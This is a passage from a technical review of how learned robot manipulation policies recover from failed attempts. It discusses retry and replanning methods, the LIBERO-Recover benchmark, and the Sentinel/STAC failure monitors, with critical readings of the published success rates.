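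FAR changes the policy itself between attempts. A network trained to estimate progress is used to find the chunks during which the estimate fell most. At those points the software samples alternative chunks, discards those too close to or too far from the failed chunk, and keeps those a second network rates highest. Ten short training steps, which take 1.5 to 3 seconds, then make the alternatives more likely and the failed chunk less likely. FAR also adds small random disturbances to the actions during retries. On the same six settings, the success rate was 72.8% with the training alone, 72.0% with the disturbances alone and 74.9% with both. These rates are only four to seven points higher than with plain retries, and many of the failures remain.

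Hao and colleagues also tried having the robot react during an attempt, as soon as the progress estimate fell, instead of waiting for the attempt to end. This reduced success to 56.2%, close to the 54.0% that a single attempt averages in these settings. On the door, success was 42.7%, against 80.7% for plain retries. The robot kept returning to places it had already visited and stopped making progress, a problem similar to the repeated restarts that frequent replanning causes. Letting a doubtful attempt continue risked a failure but sometimes finished the task.

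### After a failed grasp

Retries in *FAR* begin with the arm back at its starting pose. A robot that adjusts its execution within one attempt has to continue from wherever the error left it. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation. They ran six policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks, used a vision-language model to find the moment each failed attempt went wrong, and saved the simulator's state after the error. This produced 2,178 scenarios at four levels of difficulty. A policy starts from the failure with the original instruction and up to 520 actions, the same limit as in an ordinary attempt, so a low score isn't simply due to time lost in the failed attempt.

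The table averages the published success rates over the benchmark's four suites.

| What recovery requires | π0 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | 46.8% | 30.4% |
| Adapting to an object that has moved a little | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Restoring an object first, such as a displaced bowl | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Clearing something else out of the way | 4.3% | 1.3% |

GR00T N1.5 succeeds in 86.5% of ordinary LIBERO attempts in the same paper, yet it recovers less than a third of the time even when the scene has barely changed. The exact figures may be unreliable, because π0 and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, have identical scores at all four levels of LIBERO-100, the suite with the most tasks, which may be a copying error. Scores fall as difficulty rises for most of the models, though not in every suite.

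The recorded failures show why a new image may not help. In one, the robot misses a black bowl and carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, a juice carton has fallen on its side, and the robot keeps reaching for it as if it were upright. In a third, a bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle, and the robot repeats the normal grasp, pushing the objects farther out of place. The policies in this benchmark replan every eight actions, or 0.4 seconds, so they receive many images of the empty gripper or the fallen carton but don't change what they do in response.

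Some of these attempts may already have been likely to fail before the visible error. Liu and colleagues report success rates for the phases before and after each failure, averaged over the models. The rates fall from 15.0% to 6.7% on the spatial suite and from 38.3% to 5.0% on the object suite. If the rate before failure comes from reruns that start before the error, as one example in the paper suggests, it is far below the models' usual rates on LIBERO. Hard starting positions would lower it, but bad luck in the original attempts would not. The paper defines this measure too loosely to settle the question.

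Policies recovered less often in all four suites as Liu and colleagues raised the execution horizon from 4 to 32 actions. The experiment is hard to interpret because the paper also describes the policies as predicting only eight actions at a time, too few for a horizon of 32. The trend still suggests that recovery depends on how often the policy gets new images as well as on its skill.

Adding 3,184 human recovery demonstrations to the training data modestly improved recovery from saved failures but did little to reduce the errors robots made in normal attempts. GR00T N1.5's success rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% on the recovery scenarios and from 86.5% to 87.2% on ordinary LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery score across the suites rose from 23.0% to 25.4% (the paper's text gives 20.8% as the starting point), while its success rate on ordinary LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 96.6%.

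*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted recoveries within single episodes. A large vision-language model writes a short control program for the robot instead of using action chunks. It observes the result and rewrites the program every 50 steps, up to ten times in a 500-step episode. On 57 simulated tasks with one episode each, the robot succeeded 20 times with rewriting and twice when the model wrote the program only once.

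In a larger set of 75 pick-and-place episodes, 55 contained a failed grasp, which Naouali and colleagues define as a closed gripper near an object that is still on the surface. The robot later lifted the object in 15 of the 55 (27.3%), after a median of three program rewrites. Looking again and changing the program prevented some failures, but in the other 40 episodes the robot had a series of near misses and ran out of time without lifting the object. Naouali and colleagues write that replanning "cannot buy more time" and suggest a longer limit or more frequent rewriting, but they tested neither. Testing a longer limit would show how many of the 40 were close to success and how many were stuck. The 15 recoveries count only lifting, so some of those episodes could still have ended in a failed placement.

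This case favours replanning because the model can change its strategy and receives the exact positions of the objects. In the same paper, a VLA called VLA-0 typically failed by stalling or repeating one error, such as closing the gripper just behind the object.

### Changing the instruction

If a policy repeats its mistake after receiving a new image, a different instruction may work better. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for two-armed mobile robots that divides long tasks into short skills such as picking or placing. Policies based on π0.5 carry out the skills. A language model chooses the next skill and writes its instruction, and another model call checks camera images to decide whether the skill worked. After a failure, the robot can retry the skill or request a new plan.

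The comparison below isolates the effect of the new plan. In the restricted version, the robot still checks its results but can only retry the current skill. Each cell covers ten simulated trials.

| Task | Retries only | Retries and new plans |
|---|---|---|
| Push a radio | 70% | 70% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 40% | 60% |
| Stack storage items | 30% | 70% |
| Fetch beer | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 65% |

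The gap is 10 successes in 40 trials, a little over two standard errors. In the full system, 39% of successful episodes needed at least one new plan. If that percentage refers to these 26 successes, it amounts to 10 episodes, the same number as the gap.

The paper's example is a can that falls outside the bin. Retrying the placement can't work because the gripper is empty, but with a new plan the robot can drive to the can, pick it up and try again. The policy can already do each of these steps but doesn't choose them without being prompted. In terms of the ceiling model, the new plan gives the same skills a different input, so a failure that was systematic under the old instruction becomes recoverable. None of the four adjustments does this, because they only change how the robot executes the current instruction.

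Replanning also has limits. The paper describes episodes in which the robot keeps correcting its position without finishing the task, and the model that checks the images sometimes accepts a failed skill as complete. With only ten trials per task, the results for individual tasks are weak evidence.

### Erratic failures and steady ones

Adaptive methods need a signal before they can act, and some failures give none. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a steady failure, the policy stalls or consistently follows a wrong plan, such as placing an object in the wrong spot.

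Their monitor, Sentinel, uses a different method for each. For erratic failures it uses a consistency measure called STAC. If the policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8, the last 8 steps of one chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. At every call, STAC samples a batch of chunks and measures how far the new batch's distribution over these shared steps lies from the old one's. It adds these distances over the episode:

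η = D(batch 1, batch 2) + D(batch 2, batch 3) + …

If half the samples go left and half go right at both calls, the distance is small, even though single samples from the two calls would disagree half the time. If all samples go left at one call and right at the next, the distance is large. An alarm sounds when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals in successful runs. This limits false alarms to about 5% of new runs that resemble those successes.

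On a simulated task in which two arms close a box, STAC flagged 99% of the erratic failures and raised no alarm on 94% of the successful attempts. A comparison method that used only the variance of the sampled actions flagged 26% of the erratic failures. Variance also worked poorly on Push-T, because successful and failed attempts both produced widely spread samples. Disagreement within one batch, which some methods use to decide when to shorten a chunk, is therefore a weak sign of failure, and a change of plan between batches is a stronger one.

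STAC found only 44% of failures in tests that mostly produced steady errors. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the attempt to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. Together they found 93% of failures and raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. The video model takes about 14 seconds to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a robot that is steadily wrong rarely needs an immediate stop. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the video model caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful attempts.

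An adjustment triggered by changes in the robot's plan would therefore miss more than half of these steady failures, and the robot would continue as before. Drawing more samples doesn't help, as in the earlier example of the red and blue cups.

Whether a failure is erratic or steady doesn't determine whether it is random or systematic. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy may be erratic on every attempt and fail in a different way each time. STAC would detect these failures, but retrying would not fix them. A steady failure can also be random, if the policy happens to draw a bad plan and then follows it consistently. Measuring which failures an adjustment can fix requires repeated attempts from the same starting position as well as a monitor.

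### Errors that can't be undone

Preventing an error has the greatest advantage over retrying when the error can't be undone. A robot can try again after missing a cup, but not after pushing it off the table. If a new image just before contact shows that the cup has moved, the robot can correct its reach before knocking it over. Even a correction that only turns a collision into a miss lets the robot try again.

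In the damage version of the model, with p = 0.6, halving d from 0.5 to 0.25 raises success within three attempts from 74.4% to 83.4%. The success rate of a single attempt stays at 60%, so a test that allows only one attempt would show no benefit. Methods that shorten chunks around a grasp, such as PACE and BCP, may have a similar benefit that their success rates don't show.

Whether a failure can be prevented depends on when the policy intervenes. For one failed attempt by GR00T at stacking bowls, *LIBERO-Recover* saved the simulator's state every 20 actions and reran the policy from each saved state. GR00T completed the task from the first two states, both before the error, but not from the states during or after it. Restarting before the error could therefore have prevented the failure, but once the error had happened, the same policy could only postpone the end of the episode. This was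 a single attempt, chosen for illustration.

Agia and colleagues make a similar argument for catching erratic behaviour quickly, since a robot behaving erratically can knock over objects or end up in a state that is hard to reset. But they designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes Sentinel, describes its monitoring methods as detecting impending failures. The published detection times don't show which description is more accurate. On the box-closing task in unfamiliar conditions, STAC raised its alarm after 14.7 seconds on average, but that time is measured from the start of the attempt, so it doesn't show how long before the damage the alarm came.

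The closest measurement of harm comes from navigation. Kahn and colleagues' uncertainty penalty made some of a model car's crashes milder during training, but it did not prevent more of them by the end. None of the papers on the adaptive methods described above measured when robot arms failed with and without the adjustment.

Such a study could borrow its tools from *LIBERO-Recover*. That paper uses a vision-language model to mark when a failure starts in a video, to a tenth of a second, and people check samples of the labels. It also reruns episodes from saved states to find the last point at which the policy could still have succeeded. Researchers could then run the plain and adjusted policies from the same starting positions and see whether the adjusted one replans before or after its last chance to succeed.
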